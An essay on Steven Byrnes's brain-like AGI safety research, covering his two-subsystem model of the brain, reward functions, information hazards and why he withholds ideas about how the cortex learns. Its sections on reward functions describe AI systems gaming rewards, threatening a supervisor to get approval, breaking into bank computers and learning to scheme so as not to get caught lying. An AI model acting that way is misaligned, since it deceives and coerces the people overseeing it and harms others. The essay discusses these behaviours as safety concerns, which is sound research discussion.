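# Withholding ideas about how the cortex learns, for the sake of AI safety

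## The cortex, innate drives and brain-like AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Brain-like AGI, which nobody has built, would learn and reason by principles similar to those of the human brain. The term applies whether engineers copy the brain or discover the same principles independently. Only a few researchers study how people could use such a system safely. The best-known of them, Steven Byrnes, writes freely about the inborn drives behind human motivation but withholds some ideas about how the cortex learns.

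Byrnes, a physicist by training, has a PhD from UC Berkeley and has worked as a physicist in academia and industry, according to the Foresight Institute's profile *Steven Byrnes*. In *My AGI safety research*, a review of 2025, Byrnes recalls blogging about AI safety as a hobby in 2019. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and the Astera Institute, a Californian foundation where Byrnes is a research fellow, have supported the research since August 2022. The main statement of this research is *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of fifteen posts that Byrnes first published in 2022 and revised in January 2026.

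### Two subsystems

The series is based on dividing the brain into parts that must learn nearly everything they do and parts that work from birth. In the third post, *Two subsystems*, Byrnes calls the first group the Learning Subsystem. It makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume and is mainly the cortex (the folded outer sheet), the striatum beneath it and the cerebellum at the back. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. Its circuits are mostly genetically fixed and supply drives and rewards.

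Hunger, for example, is innate. When the body runs short of energy, cells in the hypothalamus make us feel hungry and start rewarding the cortex for getting food. They also reduce fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. But the hypothalamus doesn't store where food is kept or how to reach it. A child learns over months and years that the biscuits are in the tin on the top shelf and that standing on a chair brings them within reach, and this knowledge builds up in the Learning Subsystem. Squirrels have broadly similar learning machinery. According to Byrnes, they end up burying nuts while people chase social status because the two brainstems reward different things.

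This division also explains why the brain processes sight twice, once in the visual cortex and once in the brainstem's superior colliculus. In a mouse, a dark shape growing larger overhead triggers flight through brainstem circuits alone. Byrnes argues that evolution could not have run this reflex through the visual cortex, because cortical cells take on their roles through experience and the genome cannot specify in advance which of them will respond to hawks. The same problem arises for learned concepts such as debt, popularity and soy sauce. It is harder to explain how fixed circuits come to react to such concepts at all. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes Byrnes's proposal that the brain contains "Thought Assessors", circuits that tie concepts to instincts by learning to predict, from a person's current thoughts, what the Steering Subsystem is about to do.

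### Learning from scratch, and one algorithm or many

Byrnes claims that the larger subsystem learns from scratch. In the second post, *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he defines this as a system whose first outputs help the organism no more often than random outputs would, and improve only through learning within that organism's lifetime. An empty flash drive fits the definition, as does an artificial neural network whose connection strengths start out random.

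Byrnes's account differs from the old doctrine of the blank slate because the genome still provides the rules by which connections change, the rules for turning inputs into outputs, a large-scale wiring plan and settings such as the speed of learning. Nor does the account favor nurture over nature. Byrnes imagines a bird that hatches able to recognize good song but not knowing how to sing it. The bird would learn by trial and error, and people would still rightly call the song innate.

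Cortical uniformity is the further hypothesis that every part of the cortex runs more or less the same algorithm. The parts differ in their layers, cells and connections, and Glasser and colleagues distinguished 180 areas in 2016. Byrnes treats these differences as different settings of a single algorithm. He points out that the six-layered cortex shades gradually into the three-layered kind, which would be strange if the two ran unrelated algorithms. If uniformity holds, someone who understood one patch of cortex in working detail would be well on the way to understanding all of it, and "the cortical learning algorithm" would be a single thing that one person or laboratory could discover. Even without strict uniformity, Byrnes expects the learning algorithm to be far simpler than the knowledge it produces, much as the code that trains a neural network is far simpler than the trained network.

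The two hypotheses support one another. An adult's cortex handles vision, speech, movement and planning. If one algorithm does all of this, the differences between parts of the cortex presumably come from what each part has learned, just as a single neural network design can learn to produce text, images or robot movements. However, this inference depends on the cortex being uniform, and opinions differ on whether it is.

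Evidence from newborns is more direct. If the cortex is useless at birth, other parts of the brain must produce any useful newborn behavior. Morton and Johnson concluded in 1991 that structures below the cortex mainly control newborn behavior, and Blumberg and Adolph argued in 2023 that cortical control of the eyes, face, head and limbs emerges only over the first year and beyond. This evidence is hard to interpret, however. Psychologists have disputed for decades whether newborns really imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue. A three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds in which to learn, and researchers have difficulty establishing which part of an infant's brain produces a given action.

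Another argument concerns granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, while the genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, so Byrnes doubts that genes dictate each connection. If the fine wiring is random, the cells downstream can do nothing useful until they learn which mixtures matter. The experimental support comes from fruit flies, where the wiring of comparable cells differs between genetically identical animals. Byrnes is unsure about vertebrates. Asterisk also cites a finding that Fei Chen and colleagues published in 2023, that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This would be expected if detailed genetic instructions were concentrated in those regions, but it does not rule out some inborn content in the cortex.

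Byrnes's own confidence comes mostly from years of assuming that the hypothesis is true, trying to explain one fact after another about brains and behavior under that constraint, and repeatedly finding explanations that seemed elegant. This is a respectable way to test a framework, but it is weak evidence for anyone else because Byrnes is judging his own explanations.

Neuroscientists have not settled the question, and Byrnes says few of them even ask it. In a survey of opinion that he calls a caricature, he counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and the brain theorist Jeff Hawkins as broadly favorable. The other side includes the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum and evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that the mind has many inborn specialized modules. Others compare evolution to pretraining, which would mean that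 the cortex begins life already able to do useful things. Anthony Zador's *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019) stresses how much animal behavior the genome encodes, but Byrnes objects that Zador treats the brain as a whole, without asking whether the cortex might differ from the brainstem. The Asterisk essay calls the theory "far from validated in its details", though its author finds the two-part picture persuasive.

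### The reward function

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The reward function is the part of the program that computes the score. In textbook notation, it assigns a number *R*(*s*, *a*) to taking action *a* in situation *s*, and the program learns to choose actions that make the sum of future rewards large.

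The learning procedure does not specify the reward function *R*. The same algorithm can master chess under one reward function and Go under another. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, the announcement of the 2026 revision, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, which would make random moves forever if *R* were always zero. Byrnes holds that the brain also runs a form of reinforcement learning, with its reward function centered on the hypothalamus and brainstem. Innate drives are the components of that function. They differ from goals, such as wanting to get out of debt, which require both innate drives and a great deal of learned knowledge.

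A builder who had the cortical learning algorithm would therefore have a powerful learner but no answer to what it should learn to want. Hawkins argues from much the same anatomy that reverse-engineering the cortex should be harmless, because the cortex by itself has no goals, any more than a map does. Byrnes agrees that it has no goals by itself, but he doesn't find this reassuring, because nobody plans to build a cortex by itself. Anyone who wants the machine to do something must attach a source of reward. Byrnes notes in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (July 2026) that there is no neutral choice of reward, since the programmer begins with an empty file and has to write something.

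Some innate drives are probably necessary for intelligence to develop. Curiosity is the most likely example, perhaps along with a pull toward human speech. Compassion, guilt and the sense of fairness are apparently not necessary. As evidence, Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can plan, do mathematics and correctly answer questions about ethics without being moved by them. So a builder could leave out the social drives and still get a capable machine. The builder could also add a drive that no animal has ever had, such as one to increase a bank balance.

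Byrnes expects that last choice to work well for a while and then fail disastrously, once the system is competent enough to borrow the money or break into the bank's computers. Small versions of this failure are common. Lehman and colleagues described in 2018 how a student evolved a program to play tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, and it won by requesting moves so far away that the opposing programs crashed. Rewarding a system whenever its supervisor presses an "approve" button has the same flaw, because the system could get the button pressed by threatening the supervisor's children.

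One objection is that trained systems do not literally maximize their reward functions. Byrnes concedes this but thinks it changes little, because a system with muddled or varied desires is no safer than a single-minded one if it has no concern for human beings. Nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that would produce that concern.

### How brain-like AGI differs from language models

Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are not brain-like AGI in this sense. They get most of their abilities from learning to predict human-written text. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, often on tasks with checkable answers. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (July 2026), Byrnes estimates that even if reinforcement learning used half of the computing power, it might supply only 0.01% of the information that training puts into the model.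 Brain-like AGI would not start from imitation in this way. In Byrnes's view, it would choose its actions through reinforcement learning and planning, using a model of the world that it kept updating.

Readers of the post objected that bits are a poor measure of importance, since a few bits that govern a model's goals or style of reasoning may matter more than any number of trivial facts. Byrnes largely agreed. The distinction between the two kinds of system still holds, but the percentage does not measure how differently they would behave.

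Byrnes also believes that language models will level off before they reach AGI as he defines it, and that some brain-like method will reach it instead. This is the part of his position most open to challenge, because the leveling-off has not come and language models now produce new results in mathematics. Byrnes regards these results as modest extensions of knowledge that the models absorbed from people. He contrasts them with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that surpassed centuries of human chess and Go in 72-hour training runs without learning from human games. If he is wrong and language models do reach AGI, his account of the brain has little to offer AI safety, as Asterisk acknowledges. His fallback argument is that nobody knows which kind of algorithm will reach AGI first, so different people should prepare for different ones. He forecasts superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25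 years, though he is unsure of both bounds.

Few people are making those preparations. Asterisk describes Byrnes as one of "a small set" of researchers who connect this view of the brain with the problem of giving AI good motives, and names Beren Millidge as another. Byrnes thinks safety work on both language models and brain-like AGI needs more resources, but that the shortage is far worse for brain-like AGI.

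### Information hazards and differential technological development

The case for keeping quiet about the cortex draws on two ideas that are older and more general than this research. One is the information hazard, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the prospect of its spreading, when the information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A standard example is the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. Bostrom noted that a general idea can also be hazardous without detailed data, as the idea of using nuclear fission for a bomb once was. A conjecture about the cortex would be a hazard of this kind, but only if it were correct or close to correct, and someone deciding whether to publish it usually cannot be certain of that.

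In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the principle that people should speed up protective knowledge relative to dangerous knowledge rather than argue for or against progress as a whole. The reasoning is that even if every technology arrives eventually, the order can still matter. A world that learns to produce vaccines quickly before it learns to engineer viruses cheaply is safer than one that learns them in the reverse order.

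## What is published and what is held back

Two researchers who study the brain and work on AI safety, Byrnes and Seth Herd, have said publicly that they withhold some of their ideas. Herd is a computational neuroscientist and a research fellow at the Astera Institute. Since the two are coworkers, their statements are poor evidence that the practice is widespread, and other writers with similar interests discuss the cortex freely.

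### Who has said what

Byrnes described his practice soon after the first post of his introductory series appeared in 2022. A reader with a background in computational neuroscience had asked whether particular network designs would count as brain-like. Byrnes answered that such questions were mostly too low-level to matter for safety. He added that the details of the cortical algorithm were the last thing about the brain he wanted anyone to work out, because they would help greatly with building AGI and only slightly with making it safe. He knew he couldn't stop the many neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers working on them, but he could set an example by discussing them as little as possible, while encouraging work on parts of neuroscience that do more for safety. He admitted he had not always done so.

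Byrnes also withholds some of what he thinks about language models. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes (2023) considered what would follow if language models stopped short of transforming the world, but declined to argue about whether they would. He wrote that April that the question was outside the scope of the post and also "difficult for me to discuss publicly thanks to infohazard issues". In June 2026 he said that he basically stood by the post, though he regretted the word "plateau", since the models might keep getting better at some things while staying bad at others. This restraint is connected with his restraint about the cortex, because anyone who explained exactly what language models lack would also be telling builders what to add.

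Byrnes gave a fuller explanation in a 2025 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*. When the host, Gus Docker, asked what fundamental limit would hold language models back, Byrnes replied that he would much prefer AGI to come later. He did not want to correct the people trying to build it if they were on the wrong track, or give them great ideas if they happened to be listening. He said there was "not much to be gained" by sharing his ideas either way, since he had no reason to broadcast them if they were wrong and they were information hazards if they were right.

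That argument works well enough for an audience of builders, but a correct idea might also help someone working on safety, and a knowledgeable reader might correct a wrong one. Byrnes recognized that safety researchers could be in the audience too. He said he often talks with people in person about the limits of language models, as long as he doesn't give away too many sensitive details. So some of what he leaves out of his posts reaches other people, though it isn't public how many people he tells or how much he tells them.

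Later in the interview, Docker asked Byrnes to make the case for brain-like AGI without giving away anything dangerous. Byrnes compared the brain's algorithm to the fast Fourier transform, a quick method of breaking a signal into its frequencies. People invented that method several times independently, and he would expect extraterrestrials to use it too. He suggested that the brain's algorithm might likewise be more or less the one right way to figure things out. He also said that language models struggle when they have to keep a lot of complicated material in view at once. But about how the brain works, he would say only that it can find patterns, search through them and combine them, and that the details were "mercifully not fully understood yet".

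An omission may not be deliberate, however. In *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment* (2025), Byrnes told the podcaster Liron Shapira that hearing Hawkins on a podcast had drawn him into neuroscience in about 2019. Hawkins had claimed to be well on the way to understanding the cortical algorithm. Byrnes agreed that this algorithm differs from today's deep learning, but doubted that all of Hawkins's particular ideas were on the right track. He did not explain which were wrong. He may have been holding back, or he may just have been continuing his story.

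Herd researched neural network models of brain function from 2006, when he received his PhD, until the end of 2022. In the biographical note on his author page, he writes that he has worried since about 2004 about how the research might apply to AGI, and that he has become "increasingly reluctant" to publish his "full theories" in case people use them to speed up AI. The theories concern vision, memory, decision-making and the way brain networks interact in complex thought, so they cover much more than how the cortex learns. His reluctance is about publishing the theories in full, and he already has a long list of scientific publications.

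Herd now publishes work relevant to both AI safety and capabilities. He has argued that language models resemble people with no memory of their own experiences and little capacity for planning and self-control, and that adding those abilities could turn the models into AGI. In February 2026 he posted an essay on giving them human-like metacognitive skills, the ability to monitor and correct their own thinking. According to its title, this would aid both alignment and capabilities. But he has not helped build such systems, partly because his ideas have not yet received enough careful criticism.

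Adam Marblestone, who leads the research organization Convergent Research and once worked on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, also speaks about both. In December 2025 he discussed how the cortex might learn with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. He raised the possibility that any area of cortex can predict any part of its input from any other part, whereas a language model mainly predicts the next word from the words before it. He stressed that nobody knows whether this is right. In the same conversation he explained at length Byrnes's theory of how learned concepts become attached to innate responses. Byrnes thanks Marblestone, among others, for reading his drafts and offering ideas, so even people in this small circle do not follow a common rule.

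The same goes for Jacob Cannell, another writer on brains and AI safety. Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) openly defends the view that one general learning algorithm accounts for most of what the brain does. Neither Cannell nor Marblestone is known to have said anything about keeping ideas private. They may withhold some without saying so, but there are no grounds for thinking they do.

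### The open record on drives

By contrast, Byrnes publishes proposals about particular circuits for innate drives, says how neuroscientists could test them, and invites others to extend them.

His theory of laughter is the simplest example. He told the Future of Life Institute that he thinks a cluster of cells, probably in the hypothalamus, sets off laughter when it receives signals at the same time from the sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for action, and the parasympathetic system, which calms it. Neuroscientists have already found the brainstem cells that produce the movements of laughing, so they could trace which cells feed into these, look for candidates in the hypothalamus, and check whether any of them receives both signals.

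Compassion and the wish to follow norms are harder to explain. Byrnes tried to explain them in *Neuroscience of human social instincts: a sketch* (2024), after about three years of work. He wanted to write pseudocode, an outline of a computer program in near-ordinary language, that fit the anatomy of the brain, human behavior, evolution and the evidence from mice. He thought the result was probably wrong in detail and certainly incomplete, but at least a coherent hypothesis. He was still revising it in 2026. He renamed one of its signals, the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species), the "social attention reflex". He had come to see it as similar to reflexes such as startling at a noise.

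Two posts in 2025 built on the sketch. One is about "Sympathy Reward", the pleasure or distress that people feel at what others seem to be feeling, which Byrnes connects to both compassion and dehumanization. The other is about "Approval Reward", the pleasure or distress that people feel at what others seem to think of them, which he connects to both enforcing norms and pursuing status. According to *My AGI safety research*, his review of that year, Byrnes rethought and rewrote both posts after Herd found a critical mistake in an early draft.

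Other posts from 2025 deal with reward functions for machines. In one, Byrnes argues that "behaviorist" reward functions, which score a system's visible actions and ignore its thoughts, lead to scheming. A system that loses points whenever someone catches it lying may learn to avoid getting caught. He also published a starter pack of terms for designing reward functions, and a reply to a book chapter by the reinforcement-learning researchers Rich Sutton and David Silver about their hopes for AI that learns from experience.

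He is just as open about the problems with his own plans. He has two rough plans for safe brain-like AGI. The first is to give it something like human social instincts. His biggest worry is that these instincts may have good effects only in a creature that runs at human speed, lives in a human society and cannot overpower everyone else. The second is to plant particular desires in the system directly, but he doubts that these would survive as it kept learning. He says that both plans have severe problems and that he has no better plan.

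Publishing is essential to this part of the work. Byrnes imagines future programmers who have built a brain-like learner, found that the obvious reward functions go wrong, and started searching the literature for a better one. A good theory of compassion could help them only if they could find it there.

Byrnes published part of his list of unfinished tasks in *Excerpts from my neuroscience to-do list* (2025). He invites readers to review what scientists know about the hypothalamus and social behavior, to work out how newly hatched birds come to follow their mothers, and to propose a circuit for anger that would explain why it is so satisfying to find someone to blame. He does not ask for help with the cortical learning algorithm in any of the items. This is consistent with his stated priorities, but the excerpts don't show what he left out.

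### Three reasons for an absence

The published material contains a great deal about drives but little recent detail about how the cortex learns. This gap does not show that Byrnes is withholding a finished theory of the cortex. He may have left an idea out because he considers it hazardous, because he considers it irrelevant to safety, because he does not know the answer, or for some other reason.

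The largest gap in what he has published is due to ignorance. In *My AGI safety research* he says flatly that nobody knows today how the algorithm works, so by his own account he has no complete description to withhold. He can hold back only conjectures and perhaps parts of an answer, and he openly says these may be wrong.

Much of the rest is left out because it has little bearing on safety. In his 2022 reply to the reader, Byrnes distinguished questions about what a learning system is trying to achieve from questions about how it gets there. Suppose a programmer trains a network with an external memory. For safety, it matters a lot whether the network learns from labeled examples or from rewards, and how the programmer calculates those labels or rewards. It matters much less whether the programmer uses that network or another design. Byrnes said he would write mostly about the first kind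 of question, and he would have had reason to do so even if nobody could misuse answers to the second.

Byrnes also deleted a passage from the first post of the series about abilities that the brain has and popular AI systems mostly lack. A reader had suggested that language models might already have one of these abilities when they plan by writing out their reasoning. Byrnes still believed that something like the passage was true, but said that it would take work to pin down and wasn't very relevant to the post. Without that explanation, readers could easily have thought he removed it for safety reasons.

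A detail may be withheld because publishing it could be harmful or because it does little for safety, and often both reasons apply. When a detail does little for safety, even a modest chance of harm may be enough to justify leaving it out. Byrnes used this reasoning in 2022, arguing that the details of the cortical algorithm would be very useful to people building AI but only slightly useful to him. His decision would have been much harder if those details had been vital to safety.

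Some information goes unpublished for more ordinary reasons. In September 2026 Byrnes noted on the to-do list that he had made good progress in extending his account of social instincts but hadn't written it up. A footnote to the same list mentions three groups that had considered building secure test environments for AI. He names people involved in two of them but leaves out the third because that group never announced its plans. Since there are many possible reasons for a gap, it is safest to call an idea withheld only when the person withholding it has said so.

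### A test for sorting ideas

Whether an idea ought to be held back is a separate question from whether anyone has held it back. A rough test is to assume the idea is correct, then ask whether it would help someone build the learner and whether it would help someone choose the learner's goals. An idea that helps only with building is the natural candidate to withhold, while one that helps only with choosing goals is safe to publish. If an idea helps with both, someone has to weigh the two uses or find a way to separate them. An idea that helps with neither may still be worth publishing for another reason, such as its value to policymakers.

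In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Byrnes considers connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons. He argues that a map of the cortex would mostly record what one animal had learned, much as the numbers inside a trained network do, and would give only indirect information about the learning procedure. A map of the hypothalamus and brainstem would show hundreds of inborn circuits, which is what someone trying to understand drives needs. He therefore supports connectomics, which fits his general wish that scientists understand the drives before the cortex.

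The test gives the direction of an idea's effects but not their size. Beren Millidge, who worked at the AI company Conjecture, has proposed a far stricter standard that accounts for size. Under this standard, an idea counts as hazardous only if there is strong evidence that it advances AI by more than a typical paper at a leading conference and works in real systems at scale. The idea must also be new to the field and have no bearing on safety. Hardly any conjecture about the cortex could meet this standard, because nobody has built a system to try it in.

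Byrnes thinks that demanding results at scale is the wrong standard for neuroscience. He compares today's AI to aircraft in a world where nobody has yet built a rocket. Inventing rocket fuel would be a big step toward rockets, but it wouldn't make any aircraft fly better. Similarly, one correct piece of the brain's algorithm might do nothing impressive until someone found the others. This is a good argument, but it also means that a dangerous idea can look exactly like a useless one, so anyone applying the two-question test has to rely on judgment. Five cases from Byrnes's own work show how much judgment the test requires.

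#### The 2020 post on the neocortex

Byrnes's *My computational framework for the brain* (2020) contains the sort of material that he later tried to avoid. Its section "What is the neocortical algorithm?" proposes that the cortex searches for models that correctly predict its inputs, favors those that also predict reward, and combines simple models into more complicated ones. Later in the post, Byrnes urges neuroscientists to reverse-engineer the brainstem and hypothalamus first and the cortex second, "if at all". He was already worried about the order of discovery, but he had not yet concluded that he should say less about the cortex himself.

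By the two-question test, the section on the algorithm is about building the learner, and the sections on steering are about choosing its goals. An author could publish the sections on steering alone, but they would not be entirely independent of the algorithm. Byrnes wrote at the time that his *main* reason for believing that the cortex learns from scratch was his view of how its algorithm works. All his safety work depends on the division of the brain into two subsystems, and that division drew some of its support from material he would now rather not discuss.

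The post probably posed little practical danger. Byrnes said that he claimed almost no originality, and that nearly everything in it, along with its opposite, could be found in the scientific literature. He has left the post online, with a 2022 notice that points readers to corrections and retractions.

#### The estimate that one gaming PC is enough

Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (January 2023) gives a 75% chance that a single then-current high-end gaming PC, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, would be enough to run a human-level AGI at human speed. By "human-level" Byrnes meant able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. The estimate covers running the system, not training it, and assumes that people have already spent a few years making the algorithm efficient.

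The calculation starts from a report in which Joe Carlsmith estimated the computing power of the brain. Carlsmith multiplied 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, by 0.1 to 1 signals per second at each, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. Byrnes thought the top of this range too cautious and reduced it to 10¹⁴. Carlsmith also allowed between 1 and 100 arithmetical operations for each signal, and Byrnes chose 1. In support he cited a paper on the neurons of the cortex, according to which some of what their branches and synapses do amounts to a few simple logical steps. That makes at most

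10¹⁴ signals per second × 1 operation per signal = 10¹⁴ operations per second.

At the time, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷, or 3,000 times as much.

Byrnes thought the true requirement might be lower still, perhaps by another factor of 100, because a chip could run the brain's learning procedure directly instead of imitating neurons that run it. He compared this to multiplying two numbers on a laptop, which is far quicker than using the laptop to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator. The comparison explains why there should be some saving, but not why it should be a hundredfold. Byrnes said he was giving that figure "without justification", and didn't say whether he was guessing or had a reason he preferred not to share.

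The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, but he argues that what it has learned would fit into 100 billion bits (about 12.5 gigabytes) or fewer.

The headline figure hardly helps anyone build the learner, since a person who knows that a gaming PC is powerful enough still doesn't know what program to run on it. It doesn't help with choosing goals either. Its main use is in policy. Governments can hope to monitor everyone able to run AGI if it needs thousands of specialized chips, but probably not if it needs only one gaming PC. Byrnes also wanted to answer people who dismiss AGI because they think it would take an impossible amount of electricity, and to find out whether an AGI could keep itself going without a human economy to make its chips.

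Publishing the estimate might encourage small teams to try, much as the bare idea of a fission bomb was once worth knowing. The reasoning behind it also includes claims about how much biological detail a builder can ignore, which are useful if correct. These claims are coarse, however, and rest largely on work others had already published. The case for publishing the estimate looks good, but the reasoning behind the number deserves a closer check than the number itself.

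#### The claim that a simple algorithm exists

The most awkward case is Byrnes's central claim that human intelligence comes largely from one fairly uniform learning algorithm that is more powerful than a language model. In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), Byrnes takes up the old scenario in which a small team builds a system that goes very quickly from unimpressive to superintelligent. If he is right to take this seriously, he is telling builders that there is a lot to gain, that they may not need a big company to do it, and that the cortex is a good place to look.

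Byrnes can't warn people about brain-like AGI without claiming that it is possible and dangerous, because nobody would design reward functions for it without some reason to think so. The same claim helps people who want to build it, and no editing can remove the part that is useful to them and leave the warning intact. Byrnes therefore says that the cortex's learning algorithm exists and says as little as he can about what it is. This compromise is easier to accept because the general claim is old. The idea that the cortex is uniform dates from the 1970s, and Hawkins was promoting it to a wide public long before Byrnes took an interest in the brain.

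#### Curiosity

Curiosity is a drive, so anatomically it belongs with hunger and compassion, among the subjects Byrnes publishes on. But he told the Future of Life Institute that it also makes a learner more capable. Reinforcement-learning programs solve many problems better when their programmers reward them for entering unfamiliar situations, and animals appear to have evolved a similar drive because it helps them get started in a world too complex to learn all at once. In a fully developed AGI the same drive would be a liability, because the system should always choose human welfare over satisfying its curiosity.

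A detailed explanation of human curiosity would help both AI builders and safety researchers. Byrnes discusses the drive in general terms, which does little harm because programmers already know the basic trick. It would be harder to decide whether to publish a precise, new account of how the brain judges what is worth exploring. A circuit's location in the brain is only a rough guide to whether an account of it should be published, because the decision depends on what someone could do with the knowledge.

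Marblestone's views make this problem larger. He told Patel that machine learning has neglected the brain's reward and training signals. Evolution may have built many signals for different brain areas and stages of development, which together act as a curriculum. If he is right, much of the efficiency of human learning comes from these signals rather than from the algorithm that responds to them, and publishing them could help someone build AGI. A machine could apparently be intelligent without compassion or guilt, so work on the social drives still looks safer to publish than work on other drives, but it is too simple to say that drives in general are safe to publish.

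#### The superior colliculus

The last case probably isn't secrecy, though it looks like it. The public to-do list included an item on reverse-engineering the superior colliculus, the visual center in the brainstem. In September 2026 Byrnes kept the heading but replaced the text with a note that the aspects of the structure he didn't already understand well enough were "not helpful for AGI safety".

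The superior colliculus matters to Byrnes's theory because it can recognize a few important things, such as faces and slithering movements, without learning them. For that purpose he needs to know what it detects and what the detection triggers, but he may not need to know how its layers of cells work. An engineer wouldn't need to copy those layers either. Byrnes told the Future of Life Institute that anyone can already download a small face-recognition program that works just as well. Knowing more about the circuit would therefore do little to help someone build an AI or choose its goals.

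He also left up the discussion below *Excerpts from my neuroscience to-do list*, including a reader's comment about how the circuit might pick out a moving object by activating one group of cells and suppressing the rest. Someone trying to contain a hazard would have had an obvious reason to ask for that comment to be removed as well.

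## The argument for explaining drives first and the cortex later

Byrnes decides what to publish partly by asking whether scientists should first discover how the cortex learns or how drives such as compassion work. If they work out the cortical learning algorithm before they understand compassion, programmers who want their machine to care about people will not know what code to write. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes therefore hopes scientists will explain the hypothalamus and brainstem first and the cortex second, "ideally with a very long gap between them".

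Byrnes thinks neuroscience is on course to explain the cortex first. He estimates that almost all of the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. They look only at the few parts of the hypothalamus and brainstem that send signals directly to these learning systems. They want to know how a reward changes what the brain has learned, whereas Byrnes wants to know how the brain computes the reward. He also thinks the cortex is easier to understand than the hypothalamus, because the cortex repeats one basic pattern while the hypothalamus is a collection of special-purpose circuits.

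Laid out in steps, the argument is this:

1. The cortical learning algorithm is enough, or nearly enough, to build powerful AI.
2. A builder who has the algorithm but does not understand social drives will get an AI that is indifferent to people.
3. Understanding drives adds little to anyone's power to build the learner.
4. If powerful AI arrives later, safety researchers have more time to prepare for it.
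5. So people who care about safety should publish on drives and stay silent on the cortex.

The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption, that knowledge of human drives would help someone design a safe machine. Marblestone, who wrote the Asterisk essay on Byrnes's theory, warns that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not carry over to an artificial superintelligence. If it doesn't, publishing on drives would do little good, and only the advice about the cortex would still apply.

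### Is the cortex the missing piece?

Byrnes calls the cortex "basically the secret sauce of human intelligence" in *Foom & Doom 1*. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and there are dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. Some come with computer simulations, but these are toy models with no practical use. A correct and complete theory would yield a program that could see, talk, reason and run a company. Byrnes concludes that an important learning algorithm has not yet been discovered.

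This shows that nobody understands the cortex, but not that the cortex has what today's AI lacks. Byrnes bases that second claim partly on comparative anatomy. *Two subsystems* reports that the telencephalon, which mostly coincides with the cortex and striatum, makes up 87% of the brain by volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 77% in certain parrots, 51% in chickens, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. Flexible behavior evidently goes with a large learning system, but the figures cannot show how much that system depends on the rest of the brain.

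He has another argument for readers who doubt that the cortex is so special. The design of the whole human brain has to fit into a small genome, and it changed little after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this brain invented farming, computers and rockets, for which evolution had not prepared them. This is good evidence that some fairly compact method of general learning exists. But it doesn't help decide what to publish, because it doesn't show that the method is in the cortex. If the method is spread across the whole brain, a paper on the brainstem could reveal part of it.

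The obvious objection to the premise is that a learner needs some inborn structure. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman showed in a 2012 model how much a small amount of it could help. Their simulated infant starts with a detector for events in which one thing sets another in motion. The cause of such an event is usually a hand, so the infant learns to recognize hands. If it can also detect faces, it can learn to follow a person's gaze by assuming that eyes tend to look toward hands. Following a caretaker's gaze helps a child imitate people and understand what they are thinking. Without the first detector, the same learning algorithm might take far longer to learn these skills, or might never learn them.

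Byrnes accepts much of this, which is why the premise says "nearly enough". He suggests that a system with only curiosity might spend forever finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. It would probably also need something to draw its attention to people and their language. But he expects these additions to be few and easy to supply. Machine-learning researchers have studied curiosity for years, and existing software can tell whether a sound is human speech. The system may need such drives only early in training, since an experienced system would seek new information anyway to achieve its other goals. Byrnes thinks a competent researcher might find the right combination after a couple of tries, though he allows that it might be very hard.

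Language models are some evidence for his view. Marblestone pointed out to Patel that these models learned language without making eye contact or taking an interest in anyone. So engineers can find substitutes for at least some of what evolution provided.

People who think that engineers already have a good enough learner are harder to answer. Marblestone divides modern AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals. He writes in Asterisk that researchers have substantially mastered the first two and neglected the third. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* who had worked on models of the basal ganglia also expected the main gap between people and language models to lie below the cortex. On that view, AGI would be a language model with some extra parts attached.

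These two views have different consequences for Byrnes. The basal ganglia include the striatum, which he places in the Learning Subsystem. If the missing ingredient is there, he would have to be as careful about the striatum as about the cortex, but his division of the brain would still separate sensitive topics from safe ones. If Marblestone is right, the missing ingredient is largely in the Steering Subsystem, which Byrnes writes about freely. Nobody can rule this out while the cortical algorithm is unknown. The first premise is unproven but a reasonable bet, which may be all that someone deciding whether to publish needs.

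### Would builders leave out concern for people?

The second premise is that intelligence does not come with concern for others, and that builders will not add that concern.

Byrnes asks us to imagine someone who insists that we ought to put pebbles in our ears. When we ask why, they say that our ears don't have pebbles in them but should. However long they argue, they won't persuade us unless they appeal to something we already care about. Byrnes thinks moral arguments work on people because social instincts make us care about the things those arguments appeal to. A machine without such instincts could follow every step of a moral argument and remain unmoved.

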